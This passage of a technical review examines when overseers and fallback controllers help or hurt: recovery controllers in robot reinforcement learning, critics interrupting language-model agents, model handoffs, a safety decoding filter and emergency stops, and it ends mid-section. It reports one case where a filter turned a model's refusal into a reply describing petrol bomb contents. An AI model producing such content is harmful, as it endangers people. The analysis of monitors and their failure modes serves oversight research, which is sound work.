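Each training run lasted 8 million steps. The task policy started with no skill and learned through a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in many small updates. The recovery controller was a separate policy that Daneshmand and colleagues had trained beforehand and kept fixed during the run. It took over when the robot left a permitted region around the upright pose and gave back control once the robot returned. Ten comparison runs used ordinary PPO with no recovery controller and averaged 37,954 falls each, or one every 211 steps.

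Every run had the same number of steps, but not the same number of episodes. A robot that falls sooner starts a new episode sooner, so it has more chances to fall. Three times as many falls therefore doesn't mean each episode was three times as likely to end in a fall.

The original trigger combined height and tilt into a single distance from the upright pose:

$$D=\sqrt{(z-1.25)^2+\theta^2}$$

Here $z$ is the height of the torso in metres and $\theta$ is its tilt in radians. A fall meant sinking by 0.55 m or tilting by 2 radians (about 115 degrees). The formula gives a metre of height the same weight as a radian of tilt, although the robot can tilt much further than it can sink. A recalibrated version corrects this by dividing each term by the amount that counts as a fall, so that the distance reaches 1 when the robot falls either way:

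$$D'=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{z-1.25}{0.55}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\theta}{2.0}\Big)^2}$$

The permitted region began with a radius of 0.05 and widened steadily. The *radius setting* is the total increase in radius over the run, so a smaller setting is tighter. With the recalibrated trigger, the controller initially took over at every setting if the robot sank 3 cm or leaned 6 degrees. With a setting of 0.2, the robot could eventually sink 14 cm or lean 29 degrees before the controller took over. With a setting of 0.8, it could sink 47 cm or lean 97 degrees, which left the controller very little time.

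Daneshmand and colleagues also measured each recovery controller's catch rate outside the training runs. They let a walker move without help and saved 200 states in which it had just crossed the threshold. If nothing intervened, 88% to 97% of robots in such states fell within about 15 to 20 steps. The researchers then started each recovery controller from every saved state. The three controllers returned the robot to the permitted region 97%, 72% and 58% of the time.

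### Falls with good and poor controllers

The table shows average falls per training run, with the standard deviation between runs. Each combination with the original trigger had five runs, and each with the recalibrated trigger had ten.

| Trigger and radius setting | 97% controller | 72% controller | 58% controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 | 33,840 ± 3,581 | not tested | 41,037 ± 3,226 |
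| Original, 4 | 33,182 ± 2,500 | not tested | 44,755 ± 17,222 |
| Original, 2 | 35,477 ± 3,785 | not tested | 45,007 ± 3,479 |
| Original, 1 | 33,003 ± 3,183 | not tested | 54,864 ± 3,977 |
| Recalibrated, 0.8 | 29,984 ± 8,793 | not tested | not tested |
| Recalibrated, 0.4 | 17,722 ± 2,982 | not tested | not tested |
| Recalibrated, 0.2 | 9,634 ± 2,647 | 120,080 ± 12,731 | 115,608 ± 62,204 |

With the 58% controller, tightening the original trigger from 8 to 1 raised falls by a third. The robot clearly fell more often at 1 than with no controller, but at 8 it fell about as often, given the spread of 5,182 between the no-controller runs.

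With the 97% controller, tightening the original trigger made almost no difference, largely because of the distance formula. A robot that sinks straight down has a distance of only 0.55 when it counts as fallen, so the trigger couldn't catch that kind of fall once the permitted radius passed 0.55. This happened halfway through training at a setting of 1 and a sixteenth of the way through at a setting of 8. Across the runs with the original trigger, 61% of falls came in episodes where the trigger never fired. At settings of 2 and above, the controller was in charge for almost none of the late training steps. The sweep therefore mainly varied how much of the training the controller took part in.

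The recalibrated trigger gives a much better test of early intervention. With the 97% controller, tightening the trigger from 0.8 to 0.2 cut falls from 29,984 to 9,634, a difference far larger than the spread between runs. At 0.2, the robot fell 3.94 times less often than with no controller (95% confidence interval 3.27 to 4.78). Including the 1,027 falls from the controller's own training lowers the reduction to about 3.6-fold. The robot earned more reward at 0.2 than at 0.8, but 25% less than with no controller.

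At the same setting of 0.2, the 72% and 58% controllers led to about one fall every 67 to 69 steps. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, but both did far worse than no controller. Daneshmand and colleagues describe the effect of controller quality as a cliff. They tested no controllers between 72% and 97%, so the point where a controller starts to do more harm than good could be anywhere in that range. They also tested the weaker controllers at only one setting of the recalibrated trigger, so it is unclear whether loosening it to 0.4 or 0.8 would have helped.

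### Why the weaker controllers did so much harm

A modest difference in catch rate can matter a lot when the controller takes over repeatedly. If each takeover succeeds independently at the measured rate, the 97% controller fails once in about 33 takeovers, the 72% controller once in 3.6 and the 58% controller once in 2.4. The 72% controller therefore fails about nine times as often per takeover as the 97% controller, which is close to the twelvefold difference in falls. That agreement is partly luck, because the catch rate was measured on 200 states and the 97% controller's true figure could be anywhere from about 16 to 70 takeovers per failure.

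This explains why the 97% controller did better than the others, but not why the others did worse than no intervention. A controller that saves 58% of robots about to fall should still help if nearly all of them would otherwise have fallen.

One possible reason is that many takeovers during training began in milder states than in the catch-rate test. The permitted region was tiny at first, so the controller often took over from robots that had barely moved from upright. Some of them would have stayed up without a takeover, and a poor controller may have knocked them over. The catch-rate test also measured how often robots fell when left uncontrolled, so it doesn't show what would have happened under the task policy.

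The task policy's failure to learn probably matters at least as much. The robot earned an average reward of 848 without a recovery controller, but only about 30 with the weaker controllers. A robot that falls soon after each takeover gets little practice at walking, so it may never get past the frequent falls of early training. That could account for much of the threefold increase even if the controller was no worse at staying upright than an untrained task policy.

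The Walker2D results therefore don't show what would happen if engineers tightened the threshold on a finished robot. Its task policy would already be trained to walk, so a poor fallback couldn't stop it from learning. The fallback could still cause falls whenever it took over, but the increase in falls might be much smaller.

### Constant thresholds on other robots

In a separate experiment, Daneshmand and colleagues kept the permitted radius constant throughout training on three other simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant and Go1. They did ten runs at each of four radii, given here as a share of the usual maximum. The last row is their normal method, which widens the region gradually. The table again shows average falls and the standard deviation.

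| Permitted radius | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,746 ± 689 | 25,700 ± 9,405 | 1,466 ± 306 |
| 75% | 5,038 ± 3,744 | 17,854 ± 5,284 | 813 ± 290 |
| 50% | 3,487 ± 1,747 | 8,233 ± 4,481 | 390 ± 43 |
| 25% | 1,400 ± 1,102 | 4 ± 3 | 2,010 ± 453 |
| Gradually widened | 15 ± 15 | 866 ± 718 | 830 ± 216 |

On Go1, tightening the threshold first reduced falls and then increased them. Halving the radius cut falls from 1,466 to 390, but halving it again raised them to 2,010 and nearly halved the reward. Of these robots, Go1 provides the clearest evidence that an intermediate threshold can be the safest.

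The wider regions may have done badly on Go1 because the robot could drop straight down and fall before the trigger fired. Its normal height is 0.3 m, and it counts as fallen below 0.22 m. A radius of 75% or 100% allowed it to sink by more than 8 cm, while a radius of 50% was just small enough to prevent this.

At 25%, the controller took over after a lean of about 2 degrees or a height change of less than 4 cm, limits that ordinary walking probably crossed all the time. Even a controller that usually succeeds will fail quite often if it takes over constantly. This one would also have taken over many robots in mid-stride, when they were moving faster than those it had trained on. The experiment can't separate the effect of frequent takeovers from the effect of these unfamiliar starting conditions.

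The Ant results show that a weak fallback doesn't always require a looser threshold. Ant's recovery controller was the least reliable of the three, yet each tightening of the trigger reduced falls, down to an average of 4. The reward at the tightest setting was 990, with a standard deviation of 2. Ant earns 1 point for every step it stays up, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot probably avoided falls by standing almost still and doing hardly any of its task. A controller that often fails to rescue a moving robot may rarely fail if it takes over before the robot starts moving.

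On HalfCheetah, only the tightest setting clearly differed from the others. The trigger never fired at 100%, and the differences between that setting and the 50% and 75% settings could be due to chance. Gradually widening the radius worked far better than any constant radius, so how the threshold changes during training can matter more than its final value. The settings in the Walker2D experiment are also the final values of a gradual change.

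Compared with ordinary PPO, the gradual method reduced training falls 255-fold on HalfCheetah, 43-fold on Ant and 21-fold on Go1. If falls from training the recovery controllers are included, the reductions for a single run are 21-fold, 2-fold and 2.8-fold, though later runs can reuse the same controller. When the researchers let Go1's region grow so wide that the trigger almost never fired, the method reduced falls during task training only 1.6-fold, rather than 21-fold.

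### Sweeps with other methods

Daneshmand and colleagues also varied the radius in their PPO-based reimplementation of Recovery RL. On Go1, the average number of falls decreased from 2,963 to 2,132 and then to 1,566 with each halving of the radius. On HalfCheetah, it rose from 1,557 to 2,852 when the radius halved. The standard deviations ranged from 1,033 to 4,883 across ten runs per setting, so none of these changes is clearly more than chance.

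Tightening can still help this method when the controller is poor. On Ant, there were about 52,000 falls with a radius of 0.4 and about 15,600 with a tighter radius of 0.2, although the two figures come from separate sets of runs. The robot learned almost nothing in either case.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a version of Recovery RL whose recovery policy planned ahead, and found relatively few violations across a range of risk limits on a block-lifting task. A good fallback may make the exact threshold less important, but they tested this range on only one task.

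In experiments, Recovery RL did much worse without its initial training on examples of violations. It lost far less performance when it had that training but stopped updating its critic and recovery policy afterwards. Both comparisons changed the critic as well as the recovery policy, so they can't show how much of the loss came from a worse fallback and how much from a badly placed trigger.

Tightening also helped in a small experiment in *Leave no Trace* (2017). An agent moved around a grid containing states it could leave only with outside help, called a hard reset. A second policy learned to return the agent to the start, and it took over when its estimated value fell below a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0 to 0.4 made the trigger tighter and cut hard resets by 78%, without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The grid was so small that the second policy could,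 as it learned, become familiar with nearly every state in which it might take over.

### What the task policy hands over

Ant's recovery controller succeeded after 91.3% of the handovers from one task policy and 70.4% of those from a second, which had trained without imitating successful recoveries. These rates understate the difference between the policies because the second also left the permitted region more often, 35,150 times compared with 16,366. It therefore had about 10,400 failed recoveries, roughly seven times the first policy's 1,400.

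On HalfCheetah and Go1, where the controllers succeeded at least 97% of the time, the choice of task policy made almost no difference to the success rate.

Larger experiments also suggest that the task policy matters. Four methods were tested on Ant with the same recovery controller and trigger schedule. Over ten runs each, the full method averaged 866 falls and the version without imitation averaged 30,321, though the latter's standard deviation was 34,149. Rebuilt versions of Recovery RL and of Yang and colleagues' method averaged 51,987 and 55,202. Ordinary PPO without a recovery controller averaged 37,600.

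Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that imitation steers Ant's task policy towards states in which its weak recovery controller can succeed. A fallback tested with one task policy may therefore be less reliable after that policy is retrained, even if the threshold stays the same.

### Was unfamiliarity the cause?

In the Walker2D experiment, some controllers often failed in the states they received, but the experiment doesn't show that they failed because those states were unfamiliar. A controller could perform poorly everywhere, including in its own training.

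The researchers did find one sign of a mismatch. A controller's catch rate predicted how well it would do once the task policy started calling it, but its reward in its own training didn't. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, but training reward can also be a poor measure of how well a controller prevents falls. On the other robots, part of the reward was for saving effort or keeping a particular posture, which a controller could do well without being good at emergencies.

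Ant's controller probably had a different weakness. Its training penalised strong motor commands, and Daneshmand and colleagues think this left it unable to make the forceful corrections the robot needed. They didn't test this by retraining it with a smaller penalty. If they are right, more practice in the handover states wouldn't have helped unless the controller could also use more force. Long takeovers may also have contributed. Ant's controller ran for an average of 159 steps per takeover, compared with about 20 on Go1 and 5 on HalfCheetah. Ant's training episodes lasted at most 250 steps, so the longest takeovers may have gone beyond anything the controller had practised.

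An experiment would need to compare a controller's catch rate in early and late handover states to show that tightening makes it less reliable. The 97% controller's catch rate stayed between 96% and 99% at every trigger distance that Daneshmand and colleagues tested, so earlier handovers did not make it less reliable. They report no such comparison for the weaker controllers. Those controllers may have caused more falls under a tight trigger only because they took over more often, with the same chance of failure each time. In the failure-rate formula, the probability of a trigger would then rise while the fallback's own failure rate stayed the same.

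Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty would take a further comparison between familiar and unfamiliar states that are equally hard to recover from. Li and colleagues' *RoboRecover* doesn't include this comparison either.

The experiment also used only three Walker2D controllers. The ten runs per setting retrained only the task policy, so they provide little evidence about how controllers with similar catch rates might differ. The experiment strongly supports testing a fallback before tightening its trigger, but it doesn't establish a catch rate above which tightening is safe.

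### Walking without the controller

Even the best Walker2D configuration produced a task policy that relied on its fallback, much like the snakes trained behind a shield. At the tightest setting, the 97% controller was in charge for 27% of late training steps. The robot earned a reward of 636 with the controller available but only 260 with it switched off. A policy trained and tested without a controller earned 861.

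Tightening the trigger improved the combined performance of the task policy and the controller, but it did not improve the task policy itself. As the setting went from 0.8 to 0.2, the reward with the controller rose from 283 to 636, while the task policy's reward without the controller stayed between 206 and 261.

Other robots became much less reliant on the recovery controller. By the end of training with the gradual method, the task policies on HalfCheetah and Ant practically never triggered it, and switching it off made no measurable difference to their reward. Go1 still used its controller for about 5% of steps and lost 11% of its reward without it. Daneshmand and colleagues expect the recovery controller to stay in place after training, and Walker2D's low fall count depends on it.

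## Interrupting language-model agents and robot policies mid-task

When an overseer interrupts a language-model agent, the same model often takes over, either trying again or continuing after a warning. This fallback should be about as capable as the task policy, unlike the weak recovery controllers in the walking experiments. Even so, in some tests the overseer disrupted the agent so often that the agent did better without one.

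Most of these experiments measure task completion, not harm. An agent that does something dangerous on its way to the right answer counts as a success, and one that an overseer holds back may count as a failure. The experiments also don't separate the effects of covariate shift from those of disruption. A retry can fail because the model is working from an unfamiliar context or because the overseer rejected a correct action.

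### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev and colleagues built their critic from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that when it scored one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier 94% of the time. The 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, so this figure is less certain than the number of steps suggests.

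The critic monitored three agents on HotPotQA, which has questions that need facts from several documents; GAIA, which has assistant tasks such as web research; and ALFWorld, which has chores in a simulated household. Each agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times. The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic and with rollback, the version of the intervention that undoes the last action.

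| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 53.3% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 13.3% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax's score fell 26 points on HotPotQA, while GLM's did not fall. Adding a warning instead of undoing the action had broadly similar effects. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller changes there could be due to chance, but MiniMax's losses are far too large for chance to explain.

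A better critic wouldn't have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated what would happen if the overseer interrupted exactly the HotPotQA runs that would otherwise fail. Success would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax, which means rollback would rescue only 11% to 18% of failing runs. The critic had learned to predict whether a run would fail, but not whether a retry would save it.

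The wording of the warning also mattered, but its effect differed between models. When the agent's own model wrote a specific explanation of what might be wrong, Qwen's success rate with warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without warnings. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose an agent fails a share $p$ of its tasks when left alone. With interventions switched on, a share $r$ of those failures become successes, and a share $d$ of the former successes become failures. The success rate changes by

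$$\Delta=p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $p(r+d)>d$, so intervention helps only if

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

Where the general failure-rate formula separates missed failures from fallback failures, this rule compares whole runs with and without the overseer.

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time. Intervention recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes, so it would improve results only if the failure rate were above 0.56/0.68, or 82%. It helped overall in this trial because there were few successes to disrupt. Out of every 100 tasks, intervention rescued about 11 and ruined about 6.

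On HotPotQA, by contrast, intervention lowered accuracy. In one run of 100 questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly by itself. Intervention disrupted 11 of those (19%) and recovered 7 of the 42 failures (17%), a net loss of four correct answers. The break-even failure rate was 53%, above the actual rate of 42%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying an overseer. The team runs each task with and without intervention, estimates $p$, $r$ and $d$, and deploys the overseer only if $p$ is comfortably above the break-even rate. When all three estimates come from the same tasks, though, this is equivalent to checking whether recoveries outnumber disruptions, meaning that the agent solved more tasks with the overseer than without it. The pilot is a small controlled trial, and applying the formula doesn't make its result more precise.

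The ALFWorld result is also noisy. The percentages correspond to 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions in 150 attempts, or three passes through the 50 tasks. If intervention made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in nine. The result held up on the full set of 202 tasks, where the best variant raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%, but Vasudev and colleagues treat even that as evidence more of the effect's direction than of its size.

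Some recoveries and disruptions would probably happen without any intervention, because agents make random choices and so don't solve the same tasks every time. Judging from the HotPotQA figures, a second unaided run by Qwen would solve about 11 of every 100 tasks that the first run got wrong, and presumably fail about as many that the first got right. That is as many changes in each direction as intervention produced. A pilot should therefore include a second unaided run, to show how many of the changes the overseer caused.

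Both $r$ and $d$ appear to vary from one kind of task to another, which makes separating them less useful for working out the effect at a new failure rate. Qwen's disruption rate was 19% in the HotPotQA run and 56% in the ALFWorld pilot. Vasudev and colleagues warn against carrying estimates from one domain to another, and the same caution should apply when a team runs a pilot at one threshold and later tightens it.

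They attribute the differences between agents to how well each absorbs corrections. That may be right, but some of the supporting figures don't fit the main results. Their pooled counts for MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA are 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged.

### Thresholds and the first two steps

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problems with the critic. Vasudev and colleagues tested rollback with Qwen on HotPotQA at six alarm thresholds (lower is tighter).

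| Alarm threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% | 57% |

Tightening the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 lowered the score by 11 points, but tightening it further to 0.4 recovered 8 of them, and the loosest setting had the second-lowest score. This pattern may be mostly noise. With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the 0.6 setting scored 54.7% in the main experiment. All six settings scored below the 57% baseline, which is better evidence than the position of the peak.

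Random interventions show the effect of frequency more clearly. Qwen succeeded 48.3% of the time when the overseer interrupted 20% of steps at random, and 41.7% of the time when it interrupted 50%. Random interventions at the critic's rate gave 49% success, only two points below the critic at a threshold of 0.6, so the critic, though accurate, chose moments to intervene that were hardly better than random ones.

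Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at steps 0 and 1, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly straight away. One question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen would have correctly answered Laurie Metcalf, but the critic objected and the agent began a search. The critic then objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Runs like this help explain MiniMax's collapse on HotPotQA, where its share of unanswered questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

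A rule that allowed intervention only after step 5 scored 53%, about as good as the best critic setting. This was four points below the 57% baseline, which the rule should have matched if early interruptions caused all the harm, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Vasudev and colleagues suggest forbidding intervention only in the first two steps, which they estimate would recover two or three points.

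On ALFWorld, by contrast, restricting interventions to late steps seemed to remove their benefit. Rollback at any step raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 7.9%, but rollback only at late steps lowered it to 4.3%. The success rate with warnings fell from 8.6% to 5.8% under the same restriction. Early intervention makes more sense on ALFWorld because an agent that fails 94% of the time has probably started badly. On HotPotQA, the first answer was often right, so the earliest interruptions could do the most harm. These differences are close to the limit of what the experiment could detect, but they are evidence against a general rule that late intervention is safer for language-model agents.

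### Robot arms that back up and try again

Robots can retry too, although undoing an action takes time and may knock things over. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) added a small failure predictor to π0.5 and two similar robot policies. When the predicted chance of failure passes a threshold, the arm moves back along its recent path and the same policy tries again. Like the recovery policy that Reichlin and colleagues tested, backtracking is meant to return the arm to more familiar positions, and it doesn't put back objects that have moved.

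This raised success rates on the longest simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST, and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. The unaided policies had the same number of steps, so the gains don't come from extra time. Landeg and Tambe also tried twelve settings with SmolVLA on a second simulated benchmark, MetaWorld, and all of them improved on its unaided success rate of 72.3%, by between 2.4 and 5.2 percentage points.

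The gains were much smaller on LIBERO's shorter tasks, where the policies rarely failed. On one group of these, π0.5 succeeded in 2,480 of 2,500 episodes (99.2%). Landeg and Tambe calculate that disrupting a hypothetical 1% of those successes would cause about 25 new failures, more than a retry could offset even if it rescued all 20 failing episodes. The success rate on that group actually rose by 0.16 points, so the method disrupted few successes or none.

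Tightening the threshold had opposite effects depending on how the arm retreated. The table shows the change in success rate on the long tasks, in percentage points. A lower threshold is tighter, and the column headings give the length of each retreat in steps.

| Threshold | π0.5, 50 | π0.5, 50–150 | π0-FAST, 25–100 | π0-FAST, 50–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.84 | −1.92 | +7.08 | +0.76 |
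| 0.95 | +0.28 | −1.72 | +2.16 | +3.00 |
| 0.99 | +1.60 | +0.88 | +5.52 | +4.40 |
| 0.995 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +4.12 | +3.60 |

π0.5 improved even at the tightest threshold when retreats were fixed at 50 steps, but the same threshold made it perform worse than with no overseer when retreats lasted 50 to 150 steps. For π0-FAST, 0.90 was the best threshold with the shorter retreats and the worst with the longer ones. The shorter retreats also ended at a higher level of predicted risk, so the two conditions differ in more than length.

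Landeg and Tambe suggest that long retreats use up too much of the episode when the trigger fires often. With up to three retreats per episode, the longer version could spend 450 of the 1,040 steps moving backwards, compared with 150 for the fixed version. That may not be the whole explanation, because π0.5's unaided success rate dropped by less than a point when they recalculated it with only 728 steps. The longer retreats may also have undone more useful work, or left the arm in worse positions for a second attempt.

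A tight threshold is risky for a policy as reliable as π0.5 because most of the extra warnings are false. Landeg and Tambe tested the predictor on 2,772 recorded episodes, of which π0.5 had failed 135. Tightening the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 raised the share of failures it flagged from 80% to 96%, and the share of successes it flagged from 2.0% to 6.1%. That adds about 22 correct warnings and 108 false ones. The extra warnings are worthwhile only if a retreat is at least five times as likely to rescue a failing episode as to ruin a successful one.

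At the thresholds used for the main results, only 29 of 30,000 episodes across the three policies failed without the trigger firing. Nearly all the remaining failures came after a retreat, so a tighter threshold could help only by triggering the retreat sooner. A better fallback could help more. In a MetaWorld test, physically retracing the path raised success by 2.8 points, while instantly restoring the arm to its earlier state, which only a simulator can do, raised it by 5.7.

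### When changing the threshold changes little

*FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different team than *RoboRecover* and *FailPoint-X*, and gives the robot a more capable fallback. Its overseer checks whether the robot is going for the right object and making progress. If the object is wrong, the overseer corrects the target and the policy continues. If a grasp or placement stalls, a simple controller moves the arm directly to where it should go.

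This system raised the average success rate of a policy called OpenVLA from 45.9% to 78.7% on versions of LIBERO with moved objects, changed instructions and other alterations. Most of the gain came from conditions where OpenVLA had never succeeded, so there were no successes for the system to disrupt.

One part of the trigger counts how many times in a row the overseer diagnoses the same kind of failure. Li and colleagues tested thresholds of two (the tightest), three and four diagnoses, and no single threshold was best across policies and conditions. For π0.5 with moved objects, a threshold of three did best on one group of tasks (78%, against 71% and 73% for the other thresholds), while two did best on another (51%, against 41% and 42%). Each figure comes from about 100 episodes, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

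The overseer also intervened about equally often at all three settings. On the first of those groups, it stepped in during 94% to 97% of episodes whatever the threshold, probably because other parts of the trigger could fire independently. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what tightening would do in a system where the threshold had more effect on when the overseer intervened.

Switching off the controller for stalled movements made a much bigger difference. On one group of tasks with changed instructions, π0.5 succeeded 25% of the time with the controller and 47% without it, while OpenVLA succeeded 38% with it and 28% without it. This fallback seems to have hurt π0.5 and helped OpenVLA, though these figures also come from about 100 episodes each.

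### An overseer that causes the failures it reacts to

An intervention can also make later interventions more likely. In *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, Ziegler (2026) studied this with a governor, an overseer that watches an agent search for a file after a prompt gave it the wrong name or location. The governor becomes stricter after a failed action and can block the agent from repeating it. This helps when the agent keeps looking for a file that doesn't exist, but is harmful when the action was correct and failed for a temporary reason.

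Ziegler deliberately made tightening cause such failures. Whenever the governor became stricter, the next action could fail artificially, with a probability of

$$\min(1,\ \alpha\,(\Delta g)^2)$$

Here $\Delta g$ is the increase in strictness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much tightening raises the chance of an artificial failure. After an ordinary failed action, strictness jumps from 0 to 0.75. The chance of an artificial failure is then 56% at $\alpha=1$ and 100% at $\alpha=2$. The governor records that failure against whatever the agent was trying to do and blocks further attempts, so one artificial failure can stop the agent from ever opening the right file.

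With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the success rate fell from 0.83 when tightening did no damage to 0.58 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.33 at $\alpha=2$. Average blocked actions per episode rose from 0.1 to 7.6. Since the experimenter built the damage in, the results don't show how often real overseers cause such failures. The experiment also varied how much damage tightening does, rather than how early the governor steps in.

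The remedy was a governor that *backs off*, intervening less often when its own interventions have recently caused failures. It keeps a running average of those failures, which starts at zero and rises to 0.3 after the first, and applies its controls with a probability of one minus $k$ times that average. With $k=3$, one such failure cuts the probability from 100% to 10%, and each later action that goes normally raises it again.

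Backing off with $k=3$ restored Gemini's success rate at $\alpha=2$ to 0.75. A weaker response of $k=1.5$ gave 0.50 and a stronger one of $k=6$ gave 0.71, though the results for $k=3$ and $k=6$ differ by only two episodes out of 48. One of the six tasks got worse, falling from eight successes out of eight to five. The experiment also gave the backoff rule exact information about which failures the governor had caused, which few real systems would have.

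Ziegler didn't test Gemini without a governor, but did run that comparison with a scripted agent that tended to repeat failed actions. The agent succeeded 31% of the time alone, 88% with a governor whose tightening did no harm, and 19% with the same governor at $\alpha=2$. Having the governor back off raised success to 40%, while the agent reached only 30% with a governor that intervened about as often but at random times. A strict overseer therefore helped this agent greatly as long as its interventions didn't break anything.

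### When another model takes over

Sometimes the fallback is a different model, as when a safeguard sends a risky request to another model partway through a conversation. The new model has to continue from text it didn't write. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) call this a "structured distribution shift" in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They tested every pairing of nine models, with one model writing the early turns of a conversation and the other writing only the last turn. They compared the result with a conversation that the second model had written throughout.

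On a test of following instructions that build up over three turns, switching models significantly changed the success rate in 18 of the 72 pairings of different models (at the 95% level), when about four would be expected by chance. The largest drop was about 8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano. The largest gain was 13 points, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of such a gain may come from better early turns, since the score covers instructions from the whole conversation.

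In the second test, the models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view. Khraishi and colleagues found smaller changes, of up to about four points in either direction on an accuracy score. They suggest that the second model sometimes sticks to earlier answers instead of checking the passage again. A safer or stronger fallback may therefore continue a mistake that it wouldn't have made itself.

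In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, in which agents fixed real software faults. They switched models partway through, always giving the second model the edited files but only sometimes the transcript of the first model's work. The table shows the share of faults fixed, averaged over seven switching points in roughly the first half of the work.

| Condition | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna |
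|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Switch, with transcript | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Switch, without transcript | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

When a stronger model took over with the full transcript, it recovered only 47% of the performance gap between the two Claude models and 36% of the gap between the two GPT models. Without the transcript, it recovered 64% and 84%. For the Claude pair, discarding everything and starting again with Opus would have been more successful and cheaper, at $0.90 per task instead of $1.61, even counting the money already spent on Haiku.

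This comes closer than the retry experiments to isolating the effect of an inherited context, because only the presence of the transcript changes, while the receiving model, the tasks and the way of producing the edited files stay the same. Unfamiliar writing can't be the whole problem, since a transcript by Opus is just as foreign to Haiku, yet it helped. The quality of the earlier work probably matters more than who wrote it, because a weaker model's transcript can contain wrong ideas that mislead a stronger one.

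Ganz and colleagues chose the switching points in advance, without waiting for signs of trouble, so their averages don't show whether a tighter trigger would produce better handovers. An earlier switch leaves the new model with less misleading text, but it also interrupts more runs that the first model would have finished correctly.

### Filtering for harm

The results look more favourable to tight thresholds when the aim is to prevent harmful replies and the overseer intervenes one word or part of a word at a time. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that estimates the chance that a partly written reply will turn out safe. If the next piece of text would bring that chance below a threshold $c$, the model draws another piece. Raising $c$ makes the filter tighter.

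If the estimates are exact and at least one permitted continuation always remains, the filter can't make a safe reply less likely than it would be without a filter. Every continuation it removes has a lower chance of ending safely than every one it keeps. A tighter threshold also guarantees a higher minimum chance of safety, but allows more unnecessary interventions. The share of safe replies that the filter would alter is at most

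$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-p}{p}\Big]$$

where $p$ is the chance that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely, and the average is over prompts that received safe replies. If $p$ is 90% for every prompt, the limit is 2.8% at $c=0.2$, 11% at $c=0.5$ and 44% at $c=0.8$.

A learned estimate doesn't preserve this limit. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a separate collection of safe replies to set the threshold, so that the filter alters no more than a chosen share of safe replies on average. In one comparison, they allowed it to alter between 45% and 85% of safe replies, depending on the set of prompts. The share of harmless replies rose from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5% on the three sets. The same language model labelled replies as safe or unsafe for both training and testing, which may make the filter look more effective than it is.

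An unnecessary intervention can cause harm. When asked about petrol bombs, the unfiltered model declined and suggested safer projects. The filter altered that safe reply partway through, and the new version described what a petrol bomb contains.

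## When the fallback is to stop

A stop has no training data, so covariate shift can't affect it. But stopping is safe only in some places and at some moments. A car can stop safely on a quiet street but not on a railway crossing. A software agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave two databases with conflicting records.

Tightening the threshold makes the system stop more often and changes where it stops. An earlier trigger may stop a car before it reaches a railway crossing. But the places where the system is uncertain are often bad places to stop. A trigger that fires on weaker evidence may stop the car on the rails, because barriers, flashing lights and an odd road surface can all make a vision system less certain.

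Suppose a loose trigger stops a fleet's cars 100 times a year, once in a dangerous place. A tight trigger stops them 1,000 times, 50 of them in dangerous places. If one in ten dangerous stops causes a collision, stopping causes five collisions a year with the tight trigger and one every ten years with the loose trigger. The tight trigger is safer only if its extra stops prevent at least about five other collisions a year.

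### Keeping a safe stop within reach

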